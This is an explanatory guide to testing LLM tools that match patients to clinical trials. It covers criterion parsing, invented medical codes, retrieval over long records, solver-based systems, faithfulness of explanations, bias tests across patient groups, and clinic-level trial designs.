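| Time window | No heart attack in the past six months | Last week's note mentions a heart attack in 2019 | Uses the date of the note |
| Washout | No chemotherapy for 28 days before the first trial dose | Last dose 20 days ago; trial could start in two weeks | Counts back from today |
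| Lines of therapy | At most one earlier line | Three drugs together, one stopped early because of side effects | Counts two lines, where most oncologists would count one |
| Units | Creatinine at most 1.5 mg/dL | 97 µmol/L, which is 1.1 mg/dL | Compares 97 with 1.5 |
| Similar diagnoses | Small-cell lung cancer | Non-small-cell lung cancer | Matches the shared words |
| Several arms | Arm A: no earlier treatment; arm B: earlier immunotherapy | No earlier treatment | Requires both and rejects everyone |

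Negation and "or" are especially risky when a tool rewrites exclusion criteria as inclusion criteria. "Exclude stroke or heart attack" has to become "no stroke and no heart attack". If the tool writes "no stroke or no heart attack", it will accept anyone who has had only one of them.

Many protocols express laboratory limits as multiples of the upper limit of normal, which varies between laboratories, so the tool often needs the reference range that came with the result as well as a unit conversion. Counting lines of therapy is harder, because notes seldom number them and protocols differ on whether to include treatment around surgery. The hospital should agree on the counting rule with the investigator before it scores the tool.

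Different names for the same disease also cause missed matches. An exact search for "adenocarcinoma of the bronchus" can overlook trials that the registry lists under "non-small cell lung cancer". *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* reports that adding synonyms and broader terms raised the number of candidate trials about tenfold, to an average of 950 for each of 30 invented patients. Looser matching can also cause errors, as in San Antonio, where the model confused Lewy body disease with Alzheimer's disease.

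The VERDICT team also used an LLM to audit the parsing step separately, on 348 criteria from 40 trials. The tool translated 328 of them (94.3%) fully correctly. Of the 20 errors, eight involved nested or conditional wording, seven involved negation, four left out a condition and one changed a condition's meaning. In at least four trials, the tool also lost one end of a numerical range, so that "aged 18 to 65" became "at least 18". The LLM may have overlooked other errors.

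Changed meanings accounted for only one of the 20 errors in the audit but five of the ten wrong verdicts that parsing caused in the TREC test, so the most frequent errors were not the most damaging.

A hospital can easily test parsing with pairs of invented patients who differ in one fact. For the age range above, patients aged 17 and 18 should get different answers, and so should patients aged 65 and 66. Such a test would have exposed an error in *SatIR*, whose system missed a trial for a patient aged exactly 15 because it had coded the limit as over 15.

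### Wrong and invented codes

Some tools turn each criterion into a code and search the database for it. SNOMED CT, a dictionary of more than 350,000 medical concepts, gives each concept a numeric code, but LLMs often produce codes that don't exist. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found that 18% to 54% of codes were invalid when models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had no dictionary to consult. Laboratory abbreviations such as MCV and RDW, both measurements of red blood cells, had some of the highest error rates.

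A query with an invented code finds no patients, which is the same result a valid query gives when a hospital has no eligible patients. The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit, calculated from the others. In most of the tests, this digit was wrong in more than 99% of the invented codes, so a few lines of software can catch nearly all of them.

A system can assign a code that is valid but wrong. SatIR's system coded one trial's target as cervical cancer screening instead of cervical cancer and so missed a suitable patient. *NSIDDx* (2026) reports 26 cases in which a diagnostic system coded a symptom as present although the record explicitly listed it as absent.

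*Synthetic Hospital* (2026) describes software that discards every SNOMED CT number the LLM proposes and assigns laboratory codes without an LLM. It looks up each proposed diagnosis code in the official US table and, if the code isn't there, searches for the name of the diagnosis. But it accepts any valid billing code without comparing meanings, so a real code for the wrong disease would get through. To catch such errors, someone should compare each code's official name with the original criterion. Counting the hospital's patients with each code also helps, because if no patients have the code assigned to a common condition, the code is probably wrong.

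### Three ways to handle long records

LLMs can overlook facts in the middle of a long text, and reading every note for every patient is expensive. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Evidence Localization in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared three inputs on the n2c2 set: the original record, only the sentences that mentioned a medical problem, and the ten passages most relevant to each criterion. They trained three models for the task and tested them on 86 patients.

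| Approach | Average length | F1, MedGemma 27B | F1, GPT-OSS 20B | F1, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 5,290 | 88.5% | 79.1% | 86.7% |
| Extracted sentences | 2,955 | 86.3% | 74.5% | 82.9% |
| Retrieved passages | 1,403 | 89.1% | 81.2% | 85.4% |

Extraction did worst with every model. It probably removed useful sentences that name no medical problem, such as a remark that the patient needed an interpreter. Retrieval and full reading performed similarly. With MedGemma, the difference was equivalent to roughly six of the 1,118 decisions in the test. Retrieval's main benefit was reducing the text the model read to about a quarter.

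The averages do not show how widely the results differed between criteria. With MedGemma, retrieval raised the F1 score from 74% to 90% for alcohol abuse and from 82% to 93% for drug abuse, which may be mentioned only once, anywhere in the record. For a heart attack in the past six months, the score fell from 88% to 72%, and for high creatinine it fell from 85% to 80%. Perhaps the search found passages that mentioned a heart attack but not those that gave its date. The heart attack figures are uncertain because only 26 of the 288 patients in the whole set met that criterion.

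These results don't establish which approach suits a hospital. The models read at most 8,192 tokens, so the "original record" they were given was incomplete for the longest records, which ran to 15,186 tokens. Hospital records can include hundreds of notes, and some current models accept more than a million tokens. None of the three approaches matched the 0.91 that hand-written rules scored on this set in 2018, or the 0.93 that Ghosh and colleagues list for GPT-4.

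If the experts who built a hospital's reference standard copied the passage behind each label, the hospital can test retrieval separately by measuring the share of those passages that the tool retrieves. Reviewers should first confirm that the record contains the relevant fact. In *Lightweight Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Model-Based Modeling*, database queries and text matching found no cognitive or genetic test results for any of the 364 people screened for five dementia trials.

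### Turning criteria into formal logic

An LLM that reads a protocol and gives a verdict can misunderstand a criterion, or understand it and then apply it wrongly. SatIR and VERDICT leave the second job to conventional software. Part of Anna's trial would look like this:

HER2-negative AND lymph nodes ≥ 4 AND 24 ≤ months of hormone-blocking drugs ≤ 60 AND NOT earlier clot

SatIR searches for trials using an LLM that gives each trial arm its own list of requirements, rewrites exclusions as inclusions, links medical terms to SNOMED CT and writes a logical program of about 360 lines per trial. The system then converts the program into a database search, dropping any condition it can't convert without risking missing an eligible patient. Searching 3,621 trials takes 0.146 seconds per patient.

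When both systems returned the same number of trials for a patient's main complaint, SatIR found 3.25 suitable trials per patient and TrialGPT found 2.17. GPT-5 judged which trials were suitable, and two clinicians who checked 27 of its judgements accepted 25 and 24. By TREC's own labels, SatIR found 45% of the suitable trials and TrialGPT 14%. By the original SIGIR labels, however, SatIR found 42% and TrialGPT 49%. The SIGIR labels have known gaps, so this is weak evidence against SatIR, but it shows that SatIR's advantage depends on what counts as suitable.

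VERDICT decides whether a patient is eligible for a trial that a search has already found:

1. An LLM translates the trial's criteria into logic.
2. An LLM looks for the facts that those criteria need. It marks each one as observed, filled in by a written rule, or unresolved.
3. A solver, which is software that checks logical conditions, determines whether they can all be true together.
4. The solver finds the smallest set of facts whose change would reverse the verdict.
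5. An LLM turns the result into an explanation.

If Anna had taken letrozole for 22 months, step 4 would single out that number, and the coordinator would know to check again in two months.

With GPT-4.1, VERDICT's F1 score on the SIGIR patients was 0.90, against 0.88 for the best matcher that used only an LLM. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 0.75 and 0.69. Logic alone isn't enough, because on TREC with GPT-5-mini, VERDICT scored 0.83 and a single well-designed prompt scored 0.78, but another solver-based system scored 0.70.

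VERDICT tested how often two LLM matchers followed written rules for missing facts. Their verdicts agreed with the rules 63% to 70% of the time when the prompt omitted the rules and 65% to 68% when it included them. Even when software selected the rule for each condition and supplied the resulting value, agreement reached only 71% to 81%. A hospital that has rules for missing facts should therefore enforce them in conventional software, not through a prompt, if it wants consistent verdicts.

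Some criteria are hard to translate into formal rules. SatIR keeps "adequate social support for follow-up" as a text description and leaves it out of the database search, so a person or an LLM has to judge it later. The system also missed one trial by requiring evidence of a kidney biopsy in the record, although the biopsy was a logistical requirement. Of the 57 clear misses that the SatIR team traced, 27 came from misparsed patient records or trial criteria, and the solver can't correct a fact or rule that the LLM has mistranslated.

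### Testing the explanations

Many tools give a reason for each label, and a coordinator who trusts the reason may not open the chart. If the reason quotes the patient's record, software can search the record for the quotation. A quotation that isn't there should count as an error even if the label is right.

A person has to judge whether the passage supports the label. The simplest way is to show a clinician the criterion and the passage without the tool's label, and ask her to assign one. In an example from *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, an LLM matcher rejected a ten-year-old boy from a sleep apnoea trial because the trial did not mention children. The record gave his age, but none of the criteria concerned age. *Smart Trial* (2025) found that LLMs also sometimes reasoned correctly but reached the wrong conclusion.

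Reasoning can also leave out an important fact, a fault that *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) counts separately from unsupported claims. Reviewers can find such omissions only by reading the rest of the record.

Asking clinicians which explanation they prefer is a poor substitute for these checks. A clinician on the VERDICT team compared its explanations with those of ZSPM, an earlier LLM matcher, without knowing which tool had produced which. The clinician preferred VERDICT's in 13 of 16 cases and called the other three ties. In four of the 16 cases, ZSPM's decision matched the reference answer and VERDICT's did not, but the clinician still preferred VERDICT's explanation in three of those four.

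To test whether a label depends on the quoted passage, the hospital can delete the passage and any copies of it, then run the tool again. The label should usually change to "unknown". If it stays the same, the tool either found the fact elsewhere or never relied on the passage.

VERDICT reports a related test on rejected patients. An LLM edited each record so that the stated reasons for rejection no longer applied, a second LLM discarded faulty edits, and the matcher assessed the patient again. A clinician then checked a sample of the edits, and the adjusted figures are based on that check.

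| Matcher | Verdict changed to eligible | Adjusted figure (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 84% | 81% (56% to 95%) |
| LLM with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1 | 65% | 73% (65% to 82%) |
| TrialGPT | 61% | 55% (41% to 61%) |
| LLM with a single prompt | 49% | 51% (40% to 68%) |
| ZSPM | 27% | 24% (17% to 30%) |

ZSPM's stated reasons were clearly a poor guide to its decisions. VERDICT's lead over step-by-step reasoning is less certain, because the adjusted intervals overlap and the clinician judged only seven of the 15 edits checked for VERDICT to be valid. A decision can also stay the same after an edit even if the stated reason was true. If a patient fails two criteria and the explanation mentions one, correcting that one should leave the patient ineligible. Hospitals can avoid this ambiguity by checking the label on the single criterion.

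The last test is to run the tool twice on the same records. Suppose it searches 1,000 patients and flags 100 each time, but only 90 are on both lists. The two runs agree on 98% of patients, but a tenth of each list differs by chance. The hospital should report both overall agreement and how much the list of flagged patients changes between runs.

VERDICT's solver gives the same answer whenever it receives the same logic, but the LLM may translate a note differently the next time. VERDICT's developers cite the narrow range of their bootstrap results as evidence of reproducibility. A bootstrap repeatedly resamples the patient-trial pairs without running the model again, so it can't show whether a second run would give the same verdicts.

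## Testing whether some groups of patients are missed more often

A tool can have good overall sensitivity and still miss far more eligible patients in one group than in another. Morrison and colleagues recommend testing performance across patient groups, but developers seldom do. *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* notes that trial matching lacks analyses of bias, remedies for it and diverse datasets.

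### Four sources of unequal results

Suppose Black patients make up 30% of a hospital's breast cancer patients but only 10% of those who join Anna's trial. Four causes could produce this gap, and each needs its own test:

| Source | Example | Test that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| The record | Patients who get part of their care elsewhere have no recent blood results | Compare sensitivity between groups, after finding out the missing facts |
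| The model | The tool gives a lower score when a note mentions homelessness | Change only the stated identity and run the tool again |
| The trial's criteria | A blood-count limit rules out healthy people of African ancestry | Count the patients in each group whom each criterion rules out |
| The staff | Coordinators phone some flagged patients and not others | Compare contact and consent rates among flagged patients |

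The hospital needs to know why a group is missed more often, because improving the model won't supply a missing blood test or change a trial's protocol.

### Changing only the stated identity

In an identity-swap test, the team copies a patient's record, changes only the patient's stated identity, and runs the tool on both versions. For example, one version might say "58-year-old woman" and the other "58-year-old homeless woman." Nothing relevant to the trial has changed, so a consistent difference between the answers must come from the model.

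The team has to leave out cases in which the patient's identity matters. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested how five LLMs rated the urgency of emergency department cases. They changed the patient's gender and first name in 9,346 cases and excluded 22 others because the condition was specific to one sex. An LLM can write the altered versions, but a person should check them. In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, GPT-4 added race and gender to test sentences, and the researchers validated the results by hand.

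The team should also run some unchanged records twice, because an LLM can give different answers by chance. In the triage study, Gemini-3-Flash changed its rating in 11.7% of swapped pairs, compared with about 0.4% when it rated the same case again. The second figure is needed to judge how much of the 11.7% was due to the swap.

An average difference can hide most of the changes, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating in 43.8% of pairs, but almost as often in one direction as in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the female version as less urgent about twice as often as it did the male version. A report should therefore give the share of answers that changed, the number that changed in each direction, and the share that changed when the same input was run again.

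### Results for trial screening

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model Clinical Trial Screening* (*Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, 2026) is the largest identity-swap test of trial screening. It covers 58 phase II and III protocols. For each protocol, the team created 15 patient descriptions, which physicians validated, and made 34 versions of each description. One version was a control that gave no identity, and the other 33 varied gender, race, socioeconomic status, housing, employment or sexual orientation.

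Nine LLMs scored each version from 1 to 5 on eligibility and on four other questions, such as whether the patient would adhere to the trial's demands and had the resources to take part. This produced 5,324,400 evaluations, or 20 per model for each of the 29,580 descriptions.

Most identities changed the average eligibility score by less than 0.05 points compared with the control, including white men (0.04) and transgender women (−0.01). Only homelessness exceeded 0.10, the team's limit for a trivial difference, lowering eligibility by 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.15). It also lowered the models' scores for adherence by 0.60 and for resources by 0.72. The models were fairly consistent when applying written criteria, but much less so when predicting how a patient would behave.

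Whether an average drop of 0.12 points matters depends on the tool's threshold. The drop could mean that about one homeless patient in eight scores one point lower. A tool that flags patients who score at least 4 would then miss those whose score fell from 4 to 3. A hospital can count the missed patients by running the swap test at its own threshold.

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2024) reported larger effects in an earlier study, *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models*. They added irrelevant identity facts to cases from the SIGIR and TREC test sets, which have 183 patients between them, and introduced EquityGuard, a training method meant to stop such facts from influencing a model. With no added identity, GPT-4's nDCG at ten, which measures how well it ranked the trials, was 71.4%. It stayed between 71.0% and 74.1% across sexes and races, but across social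 categories it ranged from 70.3% for unemployed patients to 85.7% for LGBT+ patients. For Llama 3 8B without EquityGuard, scores across the social categories ranged from 57.4% to 83.4%.

The choice of measure may explain much of the difference between the studies, because a trivial change on a five-point scale can cause a large change in a ranking measure such as nDCG. Suppose a model scores a patient's only suitable trial at 4.02 and an unsuitable trial at 4.00. If the patient's stated identity lowers the first score by 0.05, the two trials change places and nDCG falls from 1 to 0.63.

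Chance probably explains some of it too. Ji and colleagues had few patients and gave no confidence intervals. GPT-4 scored 73.2% for "Black" patients and 74.1% for "African American" patients, though the two terms describe largely the same group. It also ranked trials better for homeless patients (80.4%) than for patients with no stated identity, which is hard to explain as prejudice against homeless people. The models were also older, and a single relevance score may mix eligibility with guesses about adherence. The 2026 study is better evidence on eligibility decisions, but it doesn't show that rankings are stable.

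### What the swap test cannot see

Both versions of a record in a swap test have the same gaps. Suppose a tool finds 90% of eligible patients with complete records and none of those with incomplete ones. In this invented example, each group has 200 eligible patients:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients | 200 | 200 |
| Eligible patients with complete records | 160 (80%) | 110 (55%) |
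| Patients the tool finds | 144 | 99 |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 49.5% |

The tool would pass a swap test, because it gives the same answer whichever group is listed in a record. It still misses 101 eligible patients in group B and 56 in group A. The swap test also can't detect errors in the records that are more common for one group, such as the mutational burdens that some laboratories overstate for patients of African ancestry.

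An ordinary accuracy test can hide the same problem. Experts who see only the record would label many of the incomplete cases "unknown". If the team then drops those cases, sensitivity comes out at 90% in both groups. To measure the real difference, the team has to sample patients from each group and get the missing facts from the patients, their doctors or records at other hospitals.

The team should then calculate sensitivity separately for complete and incomplete records. Here it would be 90% for complete records and 0% for incomplete ones in both groups, so the gap between the groups must come from one having a larger share of incomplete records. If sensitivity also differed between the groups among patients with complete records, the team would need to look for another cause, such as the model or the way doctors write their notes.

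### Comparing sensitivity between groups

"Equal opportunity" means that a tool finds the same share of eligible patients in every group. "Equalised odds" also requires equal specificity across groups. "Demographic parity" requires the tool to flag the same share of patients in each group, regardless of how many are eligible.

The table shows why flagging the same share of patients in each group can conflict with accuracy. The tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% in both groups, but fewer patients in group B have the type of tumour the trial requires.

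| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients searched | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Eligible | 500 | 200 |
| Eligible and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Ineligible and flagged | 190 | 196 |
| Share of the group flagged | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| PPV | 68% | 45% |

To equalise flagging, the hospital could flag 234 more patients in group B, at most 40 of whom would be eligible, or stop flagging 234 patients in group A, at least 44 of whom are eligible. Neither change would make the tool fairer to eligible patients. The difference in PPV is unavoidable here because PPV depends on prevalence. Young and Matthews cite a proof that several common definitions of fairness can't all hold when prevalence differs between groups.

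Flagging rates are still useful as a warning, because a hospital can calculate them without knowing which patients are actually eligible. If a tool flags one group half as often as another, someone should find out why.

A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. DeepSeek's urgency ratings predicted hospital admission about equally well for men and women, even though it rated the female version of a case less urgent far more often than the male version.

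Narrowing the gap between groups can also reduce accuracy substantially. FairPM, a matching model from 2023, was trained with a constraint that discourages differences between groups. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* reports gaps of less than one percentage point in both demographic parity and equalised odds for whole trials, with a "minimal performance drop". Yin and colleagues also describe the loss of accuracy as slight. But accuracy on single criteria fell from 95.9% to 91.3%, so the error rate more than doubled, from 4.1% to 8.7%. A developer can close a gap by finding fewer patients in the better-served group, so a report should give each group's sensitivity as well as the difference.

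### How many eligible patients each group needs

A test that compares groups needs more patients than a test of overall sensitivity. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the sensitivities in the two groups, the standard formula for the number of eligible patients in each group is:

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level of 0.05. The last column assumes that 2.5% of patients are eligible, as in Texas.

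| True sensitivities | Eligible patients per group | Patients to search per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 75% | About 1,090 | About 43,600 |
| 80% and 70% | About 290 | About 11,600 |
| 72% and 49.5% | About 70 | About 2,800 |

The San Antonio study had 11 eligible patients and the Texas study had 21, so neither could have compared groups reliably. A hospital that combines trials to get enough patients should check whether any difference between groups comes entirely from one trial.

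When groups are small, the team should report a confidence interval for the difference between them. Suppose the tool finds 45 of 50 eligible patients in one group (90%) and 14 of 20 in another (70%). The difference is 20 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 42. This isn't statistically significant, but it would be wrong to report that the tool works equally well for both groups, since the data are also consistent with a gap of 40 points.

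Errors in recorded race make real gaps look smaller, because each recorded group then includes some patients who belong in another. A tool can also miss patients with a particular combination of characteristics more often, such as older Black women, and this can go unnoticed when the team looks at age, race and sex separately. Young and Matthews cite a study in which commercial software that identified gender from photographs was wrong for fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Few hospitals have enough eligible patients to test many combinations, so a team should choose the most important ones before it sees the results.

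### Criteria that exclude some groups more often

A tool can apply every criterion correctly and still exclude one group more often, because the protocol's criteria exclude that group more often. For example, some protocols require a minimum count of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria. People with an inherited trait called Duffy null have lower counts in their blood, partly because more of their neutrophils stay in the spleen, but they don't get more infections. The trait is most common in people of African and Middle Eastern ancestry.

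In *Cancer Trial Eligibility and Therapy Modifications*, Hibbs, Aiken and colleagues (2024) examined 289 phase 3 trials for five common cancers and found that 221 (76.5%) excluded people with neutrophil counts that are normal for someone with the Duffy null trait. A common minimum is 1,500 cells per microlitre, but the normal range for people with the trait starts at about 1,200. They cite figures showing that two-thirds of African Americans have the trait, and that 10% to 17% of those people have counts below 1,500. The minimum would therefore exclude 7% to 11% of African Americans because of a harmless trait.

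Such limits have a safety purpose in chemotherapy trials, because chemotherapy lowers neutrophil counts. But Hibbs and colleagues also found them in 12 of 24 trials that tested only hormonal treatment. They suggest a limit of 900 for people with Duffy null. Protocols already make a similar allowance for Gilbert syndrome, a harmless condition that raises bilirubin and mainly affects white people.

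The problem is much less common outside cancer. Tsiamita, Aiken and colleagues (2025), in *Medical haematology trial eligibility and the Duffy null‐associated neutrophil count*, found such exclusions in 17 of 169 trials for non-cancerous blood disorders (10.1%). This may be an underestimate, because the researchers often had only the registry's summary of the criteria.

The evidence on kidney function is harder to interpret. Some older equations included a correction that raised Black patients' estimated kidney function, and doctors have since moved towards equations without it. Schmeusser, Palacios and colleagues recalculated the estimates for 459 Black patients who had kidney surgery (*Race-free renal function estimation equations and potential impact on Black patients*, 2023). Without the correction, 13% to 22% more of them fell below 60, a common limit for trials. The ASCO Post's *Removing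 Race From Kidney Function Estimates May Impact Care of Black Patients* describes a similar analysis of 340 Black patients in early cancer trials, in which removing the correction raised the number who would be refused cisplatin or get a lower dose from 25 to 43.

These figures probably overstate the effect on current trials. *Heterogeneity in Methods of Estimating Kidney Function for Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility* (Karol, Paredes and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 231 phase 3 cancer trials. Of the 197 for which it counted formulas, 139 (70.6%) used Cockcroft-Gault, an older formula with no term for race, so removing the race correction would not affect them. Another 35 of the 231 trials used only the level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A matching tool should calculate kidney function with the formula in the protocol instead of copying the estimate from the laboratory report,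 which may use a different formula.

To find the criteria that matter locally, a hospital can count the patients in each group who meet every criterion except one. Counts are useful because a large relative difference between groups can involve few patients. In *Eligibility Criteria Perpetuate Disparities in Enrollment and Participation of Black Patients*, a study of pancreatic cancer, the odds that HIV would exclude a patient were 11 times as high for Black patients as for white patients. Yet *Call to action* estimates that admitting people with HIV to pancreatic cancer trials would affect only 54 patients in the United States, 26 of them Black.

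A difference that is not statistically significant can still matter. In the pancreatic study, Black patients had 1.95 times the odds of exclusion for poor kidney function and 1.90 times the odds of exclusion for low albumin, a blood protein, but only the albumin result was statistically significant.

The hospital can't change a protocol, but it can send these counts to the sponsor. The tool can also show the investigator when a patient fails only because of a neutrophil count between 1,200 and 1,500, so that someone can ask the sponsor about an exception.

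### What staff do with the list

Unequal treatment can also begin after the tool has finished. Staff can find the point at which it happens by recording what they do with each flagged patient. In this invented example, the tool flags 100 eligible patients in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Coordinator opened the chart | 92 | 90 |
| Someone contacted the patient | 60 | 35 |
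| Patient consented | 24 | 14 |

In both groups, 40% of the patients whom staff contacted consented. The gap arose earlier, between opening the chart and making contact, so the hospital should ask why staff didn't contact some patients. Perhaps no interpreter was available, or a doctor assumed the patient lived too far away.

Software that predicts who will agree to enrol could build such assumptions into the list. There appear to be no published tests of these predictions in trial matching, but the adherence and resources scores in the 2026 identity-swap study are close to what such software would estimate. If a tool ranked patients by the average of their eligibility, adherence and resources scores, homelessness would lower that average by about 0.48 points, four times its effect on the eligibility score alone.

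Some homeless patients find it harder to attend visits, so a prediction of this kind may be right on average. It is still a poor reason to leave someone off the list, because a patient whom nobody asks can't prove it wrong. It would be better to use the prediction to decide who needs help with transport or appointment times.

A tool can make similar guesses when a protocol requires patients to be "able to comply with study visits". The tool should label such a criterion "unknown" unless the record has specific evidence, and let the investigator discuss it with the patient.

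### Models with no task-specific training

One advantage of general-purpose LLMs is that they can't learn a hospital's habits from its enrolment data if they haven't been trained on it. This removes one source of bias, but a model could still have learned others from the vast amount of other text it was trained on.

Tests of general-purpose models have found differences between patient groups. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study of nine LLMs that produced 1.7 million answers about 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others, although the clinical facts were the same. The same research team later tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases. In *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues report that it was no better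 than GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a newer model has solved the problem.

The size of the bias depends on what the model is asked. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* describes a test of OpenEvidence, a tool that bases its answers on medical literature. Its answers on urgency, tests and treatment were consistent across sociodemographic groups, but its answers on mental health screening varied. In trial screening, eligibility scores were likewise stable, while guesses about adherence varied. A general-purpose model is therefore a reasonable choice for applying explicit criteria, but the hospital still has to test it.

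Teams that avoid training a model also can't use training to reduce its bias, although methods that do this are unreliable too. One such method, EquityGuard, reduced the gap between Llama 3 8B's highest and lowest scores across sexes and races from 4.9 percentage points to 0.7. But across the social categories, the gap grew from 26 points to 30, and the score for disabled patients fell from 79.1% to 59.9%.

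### Choosing a remedy

Hiding a patient's identity is a simple way to stop a model from reacting to it. When Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender, Gemini-3-Flash changed its rating in 0.5% of pairs, down from 11.7%. Its agreement with human triage ratings fell by 2.3% in relative terms. The drop in changed ratings was almost guaranteed, because removing those details made the two versions of each case nearly identical. It doesn't show that the tool finds the same share of eligible patients in each group.

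A matching tool needs age and sex because trials select on them. Conventional software can check both against the protocol first, then pass the notes to the LLM without the patient's name, race or housing status. Some clues to these details will remain in the text, and age may be needed again to interpret a laboratory result. The hospital should keep the identity data separately because it needs them to compare groups.

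Instructing the model to be fair or to reason carefully takes even less work, but it may not work well enough to help. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made four of the five triage models change their ratings more often after a swap, and all five agreed less with human ratings. Bhansali (2025) tested six LLMs with an instruction to ignore clinically irrelevant facts, but used only two fictional epilepsy cases, too few to support using the instruction in trial matching.

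If incomplete records cause the gap, the best remedy is to ask for the missing facts. In the earlier example, suppose staff complete half of the incomplete records and the tool then finds 90% of the eligible patients in those records. Sensitivity would rise from 72% to 81% in group A and from 49.5% to about 70% in group B, which would halve the gap. To limit the work, staff can start with patients who meet all the criteria that the tool can check and whose records lack only one or two facts.

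Another option is to use a lower threshold for the group that the tool misses more often. Setting thresholds by race raises legal questions under anti-discrimination rules and depends on race data that are often wrong. A small group may also have too few eligible patients to set its threshold reliably. Using a lower threshold for anyone with an incomplete record avoids most of these problems and addresses the cause more directly. This works only if the tool gives such patients a middling score instead of rejecting them.

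None of these changes helps people who aren't in the hospital's records, but outreach can, for example through advertisements, community clinics or direct contact. CHAI cites a study of a blood test for early colorectal cancer in which 27.8% of participants recruited directly lived in rural areas, compared with 13.5% of those recruited through trial sites. The study looked for cancer in people who had no diagnosis, so the difference may be smaller for trials that treat seriously ill patients.

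Outreach can also reveal eligible patients the tool missed. If a volunteer passes formal screening and already has a record at the hospital, staff can check whether the tool had flagged her. If it had not, the team can examine her record.

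## Testing the tool in the clinic

A hospital can run all the tests so far on stored records. They don't show whether the tool works on records as they arrive, whether staff use its answers well, or whether more patients join a trial. Most published studies stop at comparing a tool's accuracy with manual screening, as Knapen and colleagues point out. Four designs go further, and each generally takes more effort than the one before:

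| Design | What happens | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | The tool searches live records, but staff don't see the results | Does it flag the right patients in time? | Whether staff would act on the list |
| Randomised chart review | Staff review old charts, some with the tool and some without | Are people more accurate or faster with it? | Whether it helps in a real trial |
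| Randomised live use | Chance decides which patients the tool screens for a recruiting trial | Does the hospital find more eligible patients? | Whether those patients join |
| Live use with enrolment as the outcome | Staff also record who joins | Do more patients take part? | Why not, if the answer is no |

### Silent running beside normal work

In a silent run, the tool searches new records every day or week while staff recruit as usual. The team logs how many patients the tool flags, how often it fails to run, and how long new information takes to reach it. At the end, reviewers check the flagged patients and compare them with those staff found.

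Tests on stored records easily miss delays. *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* (Mazor, Farhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute that reads scan reports and emails oncologists about trials when a patient's cancer seems to be growing. The emails went out 48 to 72 hours after the scan, because radiologists had to finish their reports and the hospital had to copy them to another database. A research assistant checked 1,158 planned emails and found 30 patients who had already started a new treatment.

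The system also scored patients in a control group whose oncologists got no emails, so part of this study was in effect a silent run. Across 38,573 scan reports from the whole study, the model had a sensitivity of 52% and a PPV of 35% for predicting which patients would start a new treatment within 30 days. A hospital with these figures before launch could decide whether its doctors would tolerate so many false alarms.

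Comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of sensitivity. Suppose staff find 30 eligible patients in three months, the tool finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The tool found 20 of the 30 patients whom staff found, which suggests a sensitivity of 67%. If the two searches miss patients independently, there are about 40 × 30 / 20 = 60 eligible patients in total, ten of whom neither search found. But patients with sparse records are hard for both to find, so the tool's true sensitivity is probably lower. Reviewing a sample of unflagged charts gives a better estimate but requires extra reading.

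A comparison of the tool with usual recruitment has to count the eligible patients each one missed. In the Cleveland Clinic test of a tool for a rare heart disease, usual recruitment had missed 29 of the 30 patients whom the tool and its reviewers confirmed as eligible, according to AJMC. This does not show how many eligible patients the tool missed. To estimate that, the hospital would need to know how many of the patients found by usual recruitment the tool had also flagged.

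A silent run should be short, because eligible patients whom only the tool has found may lose their chance to join a trial while staff don't have the list. The hospital should set an end date in advance and give staff the list on that day.

### Staff with and without the tool

A randomised chart review tests people and the tool together. In a trial published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, Parikh, Kolla, Beothy and their colleagues randomly assigned the charts of 355 patients with lung or colorectal cancer to be reviewed either by research staff alone or by staff with a language model that had already extracted facts relevant to eligibility.

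| | Staff with the model | Staff alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per chart | 76.5% | 71.1% |
| Average time per chart | 37.4 minutes | 37.8 minutes |

The trial's main aim was to show that staff with the model were no less accurate than staff alone, and they were 5.4 percentage points more accurate. The gain was largest for biomarkers, cancer stage and response to treatment. But the staff were extracting facts from charts, not deciding who could join a particular trial, so the result doesn't mean they would find 5.4 more eligible patients per 100 charts.

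Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* quotes Parikh's estimate that a busy cancer centre could screen 10 to 20 additional patients a week. That estimate looks optimistic. Staff were no faster with the model, so the extra patients would have to come from better accuracy. With a gain of 5.4 percentage points, staff would need to review 185 to 370 charts a week, which would take about 115 to 230 hours, and every corrected chart would have to be that of a suitable patient.

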